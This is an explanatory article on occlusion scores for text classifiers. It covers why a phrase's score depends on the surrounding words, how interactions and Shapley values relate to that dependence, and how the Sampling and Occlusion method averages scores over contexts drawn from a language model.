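# Why occlusion scores for a phrase depend on its context, and how averaging over sampled contexts reduces that dependence

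## What does an occlusion score measure?

Occlusion is a technique for explaining a machine-learning model's output by removing one part of the input, running the model again, and recording how much the output changes. In text, the part removed is a word or a run of adjacent words, and the change serves as a measure of how much that phrase mattered. The same phrase can receive a large score in one sentence and a small or even opposite one in another, because the rest of the sentence stays in place when the phrase is removed. To reduce this dependence on context, Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, proposed Sampling and Occlusion, a method that averages the score over many alternative contexts generated by a language model.

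### Text classifiers and their scores

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative reviews. Most are now neural networks. Such a network splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Successive layers combine these vectors, so each token's vector also depends on the other tokens. Finally, the network condenses the whole text into one vector and multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, which gives one number per class.

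Jin and colleagues write this output as s(x), where x is the text. Their recurrent networks process a text word by word, and the condensed vector is the network's state after the last word. In their Transformers, the condensed vector is the final vector of a special marker placed before the text.

The numbers in s(x) are unnormalised scores, or logits, and can take any value, positive or negative. A further function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

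P(class c | x) = exp(s_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(s_k(x))

The classifier score for a class is the logit, before this conversion.

Developers often build a classifier on top of a language model, a network that assigns probabilities to words given other words. The classical kind predicts each word from the words before it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. Training needs no human labels because the words serve as their own labels (Harbecke, 2021, *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*). A masked language model instead predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. The best-known example is BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018. Its training procedure hides 15% of the words in a text and adjusts the network until it predicts them well. Given "The film is ___", a masked language model returns a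 probability for every word in its vocabulary, presumably high for "good" and low for "Tuesday". Developers can then replace the prediction layer with one that outputs sentiment scores and continue training on labelled reviews, a step called fine-tuning. A language model can also run alongside a finished classifier to supply plausible words, as in Sampling and Occlusion.

### The occlusion formula

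Feature attribution assigns each part of an input a number for its contribution to one prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the result as a vector that distributes credit or blame for the prediction among the input features. They insist that every such method makes assumptions, and they cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An attribution is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the formula used to compute it.

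For occlusion the formula is short. Let p be a phrase in the text x, and let x∖p be the text with the phrase removed. Then

occlusion score of p in x = s(x) − s(x∖p).

A positive result means that the phrase raised the score of the class under study, and a negative result means that it lowered it.

This example shows the arithmetic with an invented classifier and four made-up scores. The classifier scores film reviews on a single scale, where positive numbers mean positive sentiment and negative numbers mean negative sentiment. The marker [blank] shows where a word was removed.

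| Text | Classifier score (invented) |
|---|---|
| The film is [blank] | 0 |
| The film is interesting | +2 |
| The film is not [blank] | −0.5 |
| The film is not interesting | −2.5 |

The occlusion score of "interesting" in "The film is interesting" is 2 − 0 = +2. The word's score would be negative in the two lines with "not". If the standard logistic function converts the classifier's scores into probabilities, including the word raises the predicted probability that the review is positive from 50% to 88%.

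The +2 is a fact about the classifier. It doesn't measure whether interesting films are good or whether English speakers use "interesting" as praise. Robnik-Šikonja (2018) points out in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* that an explanation can be correct when the prediction is wrong. If a badly trained classifier added two points for the word "Tuesday", +2 would be the right occlusion score for that word.

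Some researchers subtract probabilities instead of logits, and the choice changes which words look important. Suppose removing a word lowers the invented classifier's score by two points. If the score falls from 6 to 4, the probability of a positive review falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%. If it falls from 1 to −1, the probability falls from 73% to 27%. Subtracting probabilities therefore makes words look unimportant when the classifier is already sure about the text, whereas the difference in logits is two points in both cases.

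Logits have their own weakness when there are several classes. Adding the same constant to every class's logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a phrase can have a positive occlusion score for every class and still not affect the prediction. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) uses probabilities and requires a word's scores to sum to zero over the classes, so that whatever the word adds to one class it takes from the others. Differences in probability always meet this requirement because the probabilities sum to one before and after the removal, while differences in logits meet it only by chance. The problem doesn't arise with a single scale from negative to positive, as in the invented classifier.

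### Where the method comes from

*Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances* (Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, 2008) described the idea for classifiers in general before it was applied to text. In Robnik-Šikonja's later account, the importance of an input value is the model's prediction minus the prediction it would make if that value were unknown. Most classifiers cannot accept an unknown value, so the method tries each value the input could have had and averages the predictions, giving common values more weight.

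He illustrates this with a class that depends only on whether the number of 1s among three binary inputs is odd or even, and a fourth input that is irrelevant. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, a perfect classifier puts probability 1 on "even". If any one of the three is hidden, half of its possible replacements flip the answer, so the averaged prediction falls from 1 to 0.5 and that input scores 0.5. Hiding the fourth input changes nothing, so it scores 0.

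The name comes from work on images. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier locates the object in a photograph or relies on the background. They slid a grey square across test images and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian, that probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if a ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball".

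Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the procedure to neural text models, calling it erasure. They trained three recurrent networks on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. Then they erased single words and measured how much worse each network did at predicting the correct label. The word "greatest" had an average score, over all the test sentences that contain it, of 9.5 in the most accurate network, 5.6 in the next and 0.7 in the simplest. This suggests that the better networks rely more on openly evaluative words.

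Li and colleagues computed these figures from the negative log-probability of the correct label, not as differences of logits. This quantity is small when the network is confidently right, and the score is its relative change when a word is removed. (Their printed equation subtracts in the opposite order, but that order cannot yield a value above 1, and they report 104 for "masterpiece".) A negative score therefore marks a word that pushed the network away from the correct label. The sentence "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" has a positive label, and "skip" scored −0.83 in it, meaning that the negative log-probability fell by 83% when the word was removed. In the logit version, a negative score means only that the phrase counted against the chosen class, which may not be the correct one. Jin and colleagues credit occlusion to Li and colleagues but write it as the plain difference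 of scores given above.

### What removing a phrase amounts to

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 explanation methods, including occlusion, as combinations of three choices: how to remove a feature, which model output to examine, and how to summarise the feature's influence. Occlusion summarises influence by subtracting one model output from another, usually logits or probabilities. Removing a feature is awkward in text, because a classifier always needs some input and a sentence has no equivalent of a switched-off word.

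The simplest option is to delete the phrase and close the gap, which shifts every later word to a new position. Filling the phrase's slot with a vector of zeros keeps the positions fixed, but a zero vector need not correspond to any word. Jin and colleagues use padding tokens, usually written [PAD], which are normally added to make texts the same length so that a network can process them together. Another option is [UNK], the token for words outside the vocabulary. For a classifier built on BERT, [MASK] seems a natural choice because it marks hidden words in BERT's training, though fine-tuning on complete sentences may have weakened that association.

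Deleting a token can give a very different score from replacing it with [UNK]. Harbecke and Alt fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, to classify sentiment, and it correctly classified the fragment "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. When they deleted the tokens one at a time, the largest change in probability was 1, the maximum possible. When they instead replaced each token with [UNK], the largest change was 0.35. This example shows that the two methods aren't interchangeable, though not how often they differ this much.

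An occlusion score therefore compares a phrase with a particular substitute. The +2 for "interesting" depends on "The film is [blank]" scoring 0. If another placeholder brought that sentence to +0.5, "interesting" would score +1.5. Removing a phrase can also leave text unlike anything in the classifier's training data, such as "It 's a ." from "It 's a masterpiece.", and the score may then be unreliable.

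### Why researchers use it anyway

Occlusion requires only the model's outputs. Harbecke calls it "a true black-box method". Other methods use gradients, the rates at which the output responds to tiny changes in the input vectors. Those methods require access to the inside of the network, and a model built from decision trees has no gradients. Occlusion works in all these cases, which is why Li and colleagues could compare three architectures on one scale.

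Occlusion also works on phrases of any length. To score "thoroughly condescending", the formula removes both words at once and returns one number, so there is no need to decide how to combine the scores of the separate words. The computation is modest. A sentence of n words contains n(n+1)/2 sequences of adjacent words, so scoring every phrase in a 20-word sentence takes 210 runs of the classifier, plus one for the full text.

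Occlusion scores each phrase by removing it while everything else stays, and Robnik-Šikonja points out that such a procedure misses redundancy. Suppose that a review calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant", and that either word alone is enough to bring the classifier to its highest score. Removing just one of them changes nothing, because the other is still there. Both words therefore get an occlusion score of zero, even though removing them together would sharply lower the classifier's score. Testing every subset of the words would reveal this, but the number of subsets doubles with each added word and passes a million at 20 words. A zero from plain occlusion is thus weak evidence that the classifier ignores a word, since the rest of the sentence may already supply the same information.

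## Why does a phrase's score change with the words around it?

Occlusion leaves every other word in place, so a phrase's score measures what the phrase adds to those particular words. In the invented film-review classifier, changing the other words changes the score's sign. "Interesting" scores 2 − 0 = +2 in "The film is interesting", but −2.5 − (−0.5) = −2 in "The film is not interesting", because the second sentence becomes less negative without the word. Jin and colleagues illustrate the problem with the same two words, "not" and "interesting", and consider it obvious that an occlusion score depends on all the words of the context.

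Both numbers are correct for their own sentences. The number for this review helps explain how the classifier arrived at −2.5, because it shows that "interesting" pulled the score down. But the two numbers don't establish whether the classifier treats "interesting" as praise in general, because the two sentences give opposite answers.

### Effects and interactions

The four invented scores are enough to separate what each word does by itself from what the two do together. Keep "The film is" fixed and start from the text with both later slots blank, which scores 0. Adding only "interesting" changes the score by +2, and adding only "not" changes it by −0.5. If these effects simply added up, the full sentence would score +1.5. It scores −2.5, and the missing −4 is the interaction, the part of the score that appears only when both words are present:

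interaction = s(both) − s("interesting" only) − s("not" only) + s(neither) = −2.5 − 2 + 0.5 + 0 = −4.

Removing "interesting" removes its own +2 and also the −4 interaction, which needs both words. Its occlusion score is therefore 2 − 4 = −2. The score for "not" is likewise −0.5 − 4 = −4.5.

This bookkeeping extends to any number of words. Let s(T) be the classifier score when only the words in the set T remain and placeholders fill the other slots. The interaction of a set of words S is then

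I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) s(T),

where |S| is the number of words in S and the sum runs over all its subsets, including the empty one. For a single word the formula gives the word's own effect, its score alone minus the score of the blank text. Game theorists call I(S) the Harsanyi dividend. Added together over every set of words in a text, these quantities give exactly the text's score.

The general rule for occlusion follows by subtraction. The full score s(x) is the sum of I(S) over all sets of words in the text. The score without word i is the sum over the sets that don't contain i. What remains is

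occlusion score of i = I({i}) + Σ I(S), over all sets S that contain i and at least one other word.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) prove this rule, and corresponding ones for 13 other methods, in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*. They start from a Taylor expansion, which requires a smooth network, but the subtraction works for any classifier. In their example, a program recognises study rooms by the formula 3·book + 2·book·desk·lamp, where each object counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. With all three objects present, removing the book lowers the score by 5. Without the lamp, removing the book lowers it by only 3, because the three-way interaction is zero unless all three objects are present.

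When a phrase of several words is treated as a single unit, its occlusion score is its own effect plus every interaction between it and the words present around it. The phrase's own effect includes any interactions among its words. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "He is a green hand", in which the meaning "beginner" requires both "green" and "hand". Scoring "green" alone counts the interaction between these words as dependence on context, while scoring "green hand" counts it as part of the phrase's own effect.

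A purely additive classifier gives each word a fixed weight and sums the weights, so removing "interesting" would lower its logit by the same amount in every sentence. The change in probability would still depend on the context, because the same change in logit moves the probability less when it is already close to 0 or 1.

A phrase's score changes with the words around it because neural networks don't simply add up the contributions of each word. The recurrent networks that Jin and colleagues study multiply vectors element by element, and multiplying out (a + b)(c + d) produces terms that combine a phrase's contribution with the context's. Networks also apply non-linear functions, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. A phrase that contributes +2 to this function's input raises the output from 0 to 2 if the context contributes 0, but leaves it at 0 if the context contributes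 −3.

In a 20-word text, each word belongs to 524,287 possible interactions with other words, but most seem negligible. When Qin and colleagues masked words in multiple-choice questions, they could reproduce a language model's outputs with little error using only the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses a related decomposition, in which the important interactions mostly involve fewer than five features. So although every word can matter in principle, a word's score may depend mainly on a few others.

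The split also depends on the placeholder and on which words stay fixed. In the invented example, the words "The film is" always stay in place, so the +2 for "interesting" may already include an interaction with "film".

### Redundancy

Redundancy shrinks a phrase's occlusion score rather than reversing its sign, as negation did. The score shrank to zero in the earlier example of "superb" and "brilliant", but the effect can be partial. Suppose the invented classifier's output is 0 for "The film is [blank] and [blank]", 2 with either "funny" or "charming" filled in, and 2.2 with both. The interaction is 2.2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −1.8. Each word therefore has an occlusion score of only 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, although removing both lowers the output by 2.2.

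Both problems can affect the same word. *Generating Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Deep Transformers in Financial Text Classification*, a 2020 paper, uses the example "the deal is not closing currently", in which "closing" should count as positive and "not closing" as negative. In its other example, JPMorgan "is closing in on a deal" and sources are "optimistic for deal completion". Removing "closing" from that sentence would barely change the prediction, because the rest of the sentence already supports the same prediction.

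In these examples, the size of an interaction is more informative than its sign. A common interpretation, given in *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024), is that a positive value means that features carry joint information and a negative value means that they are redundant. That fits "funny and charming", but "not interesting" also has a negative interaction, and its words aren't redundant. The interaction of −1.8 in "funny and charming" cancels most of the +2 that "charming" has alone, whereas the −4 in "not interesting" is twice the size of the effect that "interesting" has alone and reverses it.

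Occlusion assigns the whole interaction to each word that takes part in it. The scores for "not" and "interesting" add up to −6.5, although the two words together change the classifier's score by only −2.5. The scores for "funny" and "charming" add up to 0.4 instead of 2.2. Deng and colleagues consider this a defect because they require a method to divide each interaction exactly once among the words involved. Their objection is sound if the scores are supposed to be shares of a total, but 0.2 is the correct score for predicting the effect of deleting "charming" alone.

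### Do Shapley values remove the dependence?

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game, distributes each interaction among the words only once. To compute it, we start from the blank text, restore the words one at a time, and record how much each word changes the score when it is restored. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders.

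The words in "not interesting" can be added in two orders. If "interesting" comes first, it changes the score by 2, and "not" then changes it by −4.5. If "not" comes first, it changes the score by −0.5, and "interesting" then changes it by −2. The averages are 0 for "interesting" and −2.5 for "not". "Funny" and "charming" each add 2 when they come first and 0.2 when they come second, so each averages 1.1. The averages for each pair add up to its total change in score, which is −2.5 for "not" and "interesting" and 2.2 for "funny" and "charming".

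For a text of n words, the formula is

φ_i = (1/n) Σ_T [s(T with i) − s(T)] / C(n−1, |T|),

where T runs over all sets of words that don't include i, and C(n−1, |T|) is the number of such sets with the same size as T. In terms of interactions, Deng and colleagues show that a word receives its own effect plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in: half of an interaction between two words, a third of one among three. "Interesting" gets 2 − 4/2 = 0 and "charming" gets 2 − 1.8/2 = 1.1.

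Shapley values handle redundant features better than occlusion does. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) describes a test that uses optimisation to produce two features, either of which is enough to bring a network to the same output as both together. An explanation should then credit the output equally to both features. Shapley values do this, but occlusion gives both features a score of zero because removing either one leaves the output unchanged.

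The result for negation is harder to interpret. "Interesting" now has a Shapley value of 0, the average of +2 and −2, which is the same value as a word the classifier ignores. Its value also still depends on context, since it falls from +2 to 0 when "not" is added to the sentence. Redundancy also makes a word's value depend on context. If any one of several interchangeable words is enough to bring the score to 2, they share those 2 points equally, so a word gets 2 alone, 1 beside one such word and 0.67 beside two. Shapley values average over subsets of the words in this sentence, whereas Sampling and Occlusion averages over other words that could have appeared around the phrase.

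Kang and colleagues give a less artificial example, "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words one at a time, including Shapley values, attribute positive sentiment to both "never" and "fails". The positive meaning comes from the double negation, and masking "never" alone turns the score negative. A positive value for "fails" is defensible as a share of this sentence's score, but it would poorly predict how the classifier scores "the plot fails".

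Shapley values also require scores for texts with most of their words missing, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Sarpong and Commey say that how these scores are defined is often the most consequential choice in these methods. One option is to fill the gaps with values drawn without regard to the remaining words, and another is to draw values that are plausible given those words. The two options agree only if the features are statistically independent, and the words of a sentence aren't.

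### Occlusion and its opposite extreme

A word's marginal effect is the change in score when it is added to a given set of other words. Shapley values average this effect over many sets, while occlusion uses only the effect measured with all other words present. *Explaining by Removing* describes a method at the opposite extreme, which adds the word to an otherwise blank input and so uses the effect measured with no other words present.

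Jin and colleagues test a method similar to this second one, which they call Direct Feed. They give the classifier only the phrase and use the output as the phrase's importance. For BERT, they block attention to every token except the phrase and the special marker whose vector the classifier uses. They don't subtract the score of a blank text, so their result differs from the marginal effect by a constant.

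Feeding the classifier only the phrase makes the phrase's score independent of the rest of the sentence, so "interesting" gets +2 with or without "not". But a classifier trained on complete reviews may behave oddly on a one-word input, and the method cannot measure the effects a word has in combination with others. For example, "not" gets −0.5, which leaves out its main effect on the invented classifier.

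The Banzhaf value, another average in *Explaining by Removing*, gives every subset of the other words equal weight. For an interaction among k words, the other k − 1 members are all present in 1/2^(k−1) of those subsets, so each word receives that share of the interaction. The table compares the four methods on the invented sentences and the study room.

| Method | Other words present | Share of a k-word interaction | "interesting" beside "not" | "charming" beside "funny" | "book" with desk and lamp |
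|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | All | 1 | −2 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Shapley value | Average over orders | 1/k | 0 | 1.1 | 3.67 |
| Banzhaf value | Average over subsets | 1/2^(k−1) | 0 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Word alone | None | 0 | +2 | 2 | 3 |

Only the last row excludes interactions with the rest of the sentence. The other three rows differ in how much of each interaction a word receives, and in all three the available interactions change with the sentence.

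### How much do scores vary in trained models?

The most direct way to measure how much context affects a word's occlusion score would be to compute that score in many natural sentences and report the spread. Several studies have measured related quantities instead.

Kang and colleagues tested how well scores for single features can reproduce a model's behaviour. They used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to classify film reviews, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small generative model, to answer questions about longer texts. For each text, they masked random subsets of the input 10,000 times and compared the model's outputs with those an explanation predicted. On long inputs, explanations that included interactions between features reproduced the outputs up to 20% better than methods that score features one at a time. Including interactions could not help that much if the model were nearly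 additive. However, the result describes texts with about half the input masked, whereas occlusion removes one phrase from an otherwise complete text.

Qin and colleagues tested 50 open language models to measure how interactions change when the surrounding text changes. Their features were the words of a multiple-choice question and its answer options, and their score was the log-odds of the correct answer. They kept these words fixed and made small changes to the prompt template around them, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

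Across all samples where the template change altered a model's answer, about half of the strong interactions reversed sign. Only 2.7% to 6.8% kept their sign and roughly their size, which Qin and colleagues define as staying between half and double the original. In individual cases where the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions were still unstable. Interactions among many words were the least stable. Larger models and models with supervised fine-tuning had more stable interactions.

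These changes are large for such a trivial edit, but they don't mean that half of all words' scores would switch from positive to negative. A word's occlusion score is a sum of many interactions, and changes in opposite directions can cancel. Interactions among only a few words are also more stable, and they may account for much of the sum.

Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, tested how much small edits can change the scores of individual words without changing the predicted label. They replaced words with near-synonyms of the same part of speech and, among the edits that kept the label, chose those that changed the scores most. The texts were film reviews and news articles, and the classifiers were DistilBERT, RoBERTa and a version of BERT trained to resist adversarial edits. Replacing fewer than 10%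 of the words on average reduced the rank correlation between the old and new word scores by more than 20%.

The search picked the most damaging edits, so this drop doesn't estimate ordinary variation. The finding also doesn't carry over directly to occlusion, because the scores came from Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, and LIME, which fits a simple additive model to many altered copies of a text. In addition, the classifier's output can change a lot while its label stays the same, which makes different word scores unsurprising. In one example, Sinha and colleagues changed "a sometimes tedious film" to "a occasionally exasperating flick". The prediction remained negative, but the classifier's confidence fell from 98% to 57%, or from 3.9 to 0.3 in log-odds.

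*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) points out that studies of this type assume a reliable method should give similar scores to similar inputs with the same prediction. But a classifier can compute the same label in different ways. If replacing a word with a synonym changes the classifier's interactions, a method that reports the change is working correctly.

Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2023), in *Assessing Word Importance Using Models Trained for Semantic Tasks*, come closest to measuring natural variation. They trained one Transformer to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and a second to recognise paraphrases. For each model, they trained another network to mask as many words as possible without changing the model's decision. A word's score was its probability of staying unmasked, rescaled so that the lowest score in each sentence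 was 0 and the highest 1.

For each word that occurred at least 100 times in the training data and 10 times in the validation data, they then subtracted the lowest score from the highest. The largest differences were around 0.5 for the paraphrase model and closer to 1, the full range, for the inference model. Javorský and colleagues conclude that scores vary strongly with context for most words. They suggest that the inference model varies more because its decision often depends on one word or a small group of words, especially when two sentences contradict each other.

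The design probably exaggerates the variation. A difference between extremes tends to grow with the number of occurrences, and one unusual sentence can make it large. Rescaling within each sentence can also lower a word's score merely because a more important word is present. On the other hand, scores between 0 and 1 cannot show a change of sign like the one for "interesting". Javorský and colleagues had required context-dependent scores from the start and didn't regard the variation as a fault, since they wanted to find words that could be deleted from a particular sentence with little change to its meaning.

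## What would it mean for a score not to depend on context?

Unlike Javorský and colleagues, Jin and colleagues want scores that don't vary with the sentence. They call the importance φ of a phrase p context-independent if it has the same value in any two texts x and x̃ that both contain p:

φ(p, x) = φ(p, x̃).

Plain occlusion fails this test, since "interesting" scores +2 in one invented sentence and −2 in the other.

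Jin and colleagues need scores that don't depend on context to measure interactions between phrases. They subtract the individual importance of two neighbouring phrases from the importance of the two combined, which works only if neither phrase's score already includes the effect of the other. With plain occlusion scores, the subtraction gets the sign wrong for "not interesting", giving −2.5 − (−2 − 4.5) = +4 instead of −4, because each word's score already contains the whole interaction.

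The requirement doesn't determine what score a phrase should have across contexts. A method that gave every phrase a score of zero would satisfy it. Direct Feed would too, but it scores each phrase alone, so "not" has nothing to negate. Jin and colleagues choose the average occlusion score over the contexts in which the phrase could occur.

### The two definitions

The first definition replaces only the N words next to the phrase and keeps the rest of the text:

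φ(p, x) = E[ s(x_−δ ; x̂_δ) − s(x_−δ∖p ; x̂_δ) ].

The symbol δ marks the positions of the N neighbouring words. The text without those words is x_−δ, and x̂_δ is a set of N replacement words. The semicolon means that the replacements fill the empty positions. The first term is the classifier score of the text with new neighbours, and the second is the score of the same text with the phrase removed. E is the expected value, an average over sets of replacements, each weighted by its probability P(x̂_δ | x_−δ) given the phrase and the other remaining words.

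Each difference inside the brackets is an ordinary occlusion score for an altered text. In Jin and colleagues' example, the phrase is "very" in "The film is very interesting". They replace the words on either side of "very" with sampled ones, compute how much "very" changes the model's score for the new sentence, and average over many such sentences.

The second definition replaces the whole context:

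φ^g(p) = E[ s(x) − s(x∖p) | p ⊆ x ].

Here x is a random text, and the condition p ⊆ x restricts the average to texts that contain the phrase. The result depends on p but not on any particular sentence, so it satisfies the requirement. Jin and colleagues present it as the first definition with N large enough to cover the sentence. The two don't match exactly if the replacement words go into the old positions, because the text's length and the phrase's place in it still come from the original sentence.

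### The value for "interesting"

Suppose that the invented classifier reacts only to "interesting" and to negators such as "not", and that a sampled context contains a negator with probability q. The occlusion score of "interesting" is −2 in those contexts and +2 in the others, so its average is

2(1 − q) − 2q = 2 − 4q.

If one context in ten contains a negator, "interesting" scores 1.6 in both "The film is interesting" and "The film is not interesting", provided the window covers "not". The average falls to zero when half the contexts contain a negator (q = 0.5) and is negative above that. Few adjectives follow a negator so often, but some expressions do. Reviewers rarely write "all that great" without "not" in front of it, so a negative score would correctly describe its usual effect.

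The formula also shows what averaging does to interactions. The word's own effect is +2, and the −4 interaction with a negator is present in a share q of the contexts, which gives 2 − 4q again. If interactions depend only on which words are present, the same reasoning holds for any phrase:

φ^g(p) = own effect of p + Σ P(S present | p) × I(p with S),

where S runs over all sets of other words and I(p with S) is the interaction between the phrase and all the words in S. The average therefore counts each interaction in proportion to how often its words accompany the phrase, which neither plain occlusion nor Shapley values take into account.

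Averaging therefore keeps interactions, which is an advantage for words like "not". On its own, "not" has an effect of −0.5. If 60% of its contexts contain a word that "not" reverses as it does "interesting", with an interaction of −4, its average score is −0.5 − 0.6 × 4 = −2.9. This average includes the negating effect, which the score of "not" alone leaves out.

### Why a language model supplies the contexts

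The simplest way to estimate φ^g would be to average the phrase's occlusion scores over every training text that contains it. All the contexts would be real, but most phrases are too rare for this to work well. If a phrase occurs only once, the estimate is just its occlusion score in that text. If "interesting" occurred in four texts and q were 0.1, there would be a 66% chance that none of them contained a negator, in which case the estimate would be +2.

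*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) derives the size of this error for partial dependence, a related average that fixes one feature at a given value and averages the model's output over the other features' values in a dataset. The variance from using a finite dataset shrinks in proportion to the number of data points. After centring, which removes the differences in overall level between data points, this variance comes only from interactions between the fixed feature and the others. By the same logic, one text would be enough to compute occlusion scores for an additive classifier, and the phrases whose scores depend most on context need the most texts.

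Jin and colleagues tested the corpus average on a BERT classifier trained on film reviews. They compared word scores with the weights of a simple linear model, and phrase scores with human sentiment ratings. Using the corpus average instead of plain occlusion raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.52 for words, but only from 0.41 to 0.47 for phrases. They attribute the small gain for phrases mostly to long phrases being rare. *Explaining Compositional Semantics in Neural Networks via Neighborhood Sampling and Decomposition* (2019) had already rejected averaging over examples that contain an expression as infeasible for language, for the same reason.

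A language model can generate contexts for a phrase that occurs once or never, because it has learned from other phrases which words tend to go together. Jin and colleagues train theirs on the classifier's training texts, so the contexts it generates should resemble those texts. However, the language model's errors affect the average. If the language model puts negators before "interesting" twice as often as real reviewers do, the score is 1.2 when it should be 1.6.

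### What the score still depends on

Sampling and Occlusion uses the first definition with a limited window, so words outside the window still affect the result because the classifier processes them along with the sampled words. In the sentence "I do not think that anyone will find this film interesting", a window that covers only "find this film" leaves "not" in every altered text. If "not" can reverse "interesting" from that distance, every sampled difference is −2, and so is the average.

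The outside words also influence the sampler. Suppose the review opens with "A waste of two hours." A good language model will predict more criticism and may put a negator near "interesting" in 40% of its samples instead of 10%. The score falls from 1.6 to 0.4, although the classifier treats the word as before.

A larger window weakens both influences. When Jin and colleagues enlarged it, the correlations with their reference scores rose at first and then levelled off. They infer that phrases usually don't interact with distant words, but suggest that the quality of the language model may have started to limit the correlations. The levelling-off is therefore only weak evidence that little dependence on context remains.

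In another, more informative comparison, Jin and colleagues averaged each word's scores over all its occurrences in 2,210 test sentences and recomputed the correlation with the linear model's weights. If a method gave a word the same score in every sentence, averaging would leave that score unchanged.

| Classifier | Method | Word correlation, separate scores | Word correlation, scores averaged over occurrences |
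|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Plain occlusion | 0.223 | 0.295 |
| BERT | Sampling and Occlusion | 0.627 | 0.628 |
| Recurrent network | Plain occlusion | 0.649 | 0.715 |
| Recurrent network | Sampling and Occlusion | 0.723 | 0.743 |

Plain occlusion gained about 0.07 with both classifiers. Sampling and Occlusion gained almost nothing with BERT and 0.02 with the recurrent network, which suggests that its scores already vary less from one sentence to the next. This evidence is indirect, because variation unrelated to the linear model's weights could affect the correlation in other ways. A direct test would compute the averaged score of one word in many sentences and report how much those scores differ.

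Even φ^g, which doesn't depend on any single sentence, depends on the contexts where the phrase usually appears. If "special" mostly appears before "effects" in film reviews, its score will mostly reflect how the classifier treats "special effects". Readers would learn little from it about how the classifier treats "special" in other uses.

The score also depends on both the classifier and the texts used to train the sampler. If the sampler is trained on reviews in which 30% of the contexts contain a negator, "interesting" scores 0.8 instead of 1.6, even though the classifier is unchanged. Scores from two studies are comparable only if their samplers produce similar texts. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting choices of this kind, including the distribution from which a method draws its altered inputs.

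### Should the contexts suit the phrase?

Both definitions use conditional sampling, which draws contexts that suit the phrase. Marginal sampling instead draws contexts without regard to the phrase, as if someone pasted "charming" into arbitrary reviews. The choice changes how much each interaction contributes to the score. In the invented classifier, "charming" has an effect of 2 on its own and an interaction of −1.8 with "funny". If "funny" appears in 1% of all contexts but in 40% of those that contain "charming", marginal sampling gives a score of 1.98 and conditional sampling gives 1.28.

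Researchers have debated this choice mainly in connection with Shapley values. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls the two options observational (conditional) and interventional (marginal). It describes the standard complaints that conditional sampling can credit a feature the model doesn't use and that marginal sampling can produce impossible inputs.

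They demonstrate the first problem with health records of 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Marginal sampling gave body mass index no credit, but conditional sampling gave it some because it is correlated with features in the model. Knowing someone's body mass index changes which waist measurements are likely, and waist circumference affects the model's output.

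Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. For a model that predicts loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by each kind of value and set the top-ranked features to their averages. The predicted risk fell much more with the marginal ranking, because it favours features that the model uses. In a second experiment, they simulated patients' responses to a drug as the sum of 40 gene measurements out of 1,000, plus noise. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, since it can rank an informative gene highly even when the trained model uses correlated genes instead. They call the marginal ranking "true to the model" and the conditional one "true to the data", and consider the marginal ranking best for most explanations of models.

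The complaint about unused features doesn't apply to Jin and colleagues' formulas, even though their sampling is conditional, because the same sampled words appear in both terms of each difference. If the classifier doesn't use a phrase, and the placeholder has no effect of its own, every difference is zero, whichever contexts the sampler draws most often.

An older measure doesn't have this protection. *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* (Zien, Krämer and colleagues, 2009) builds on a method for DNA sequences that takes the average score of all sequences containing a given substring and subtracts the average score of all sequences. Applied to reviews, this method could make "popcorn" look important to a classifier that ignores the word. If reviews that mention popcorn score +1.5 on average and all reviews average 0, "popcorn" gets 1.5 because of the words around it. Zien and colleagues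 regard this as a strength because they also want to find features that the model doesn't use directly, but it is a defect for someone who wants to know what the classifier does with a word.

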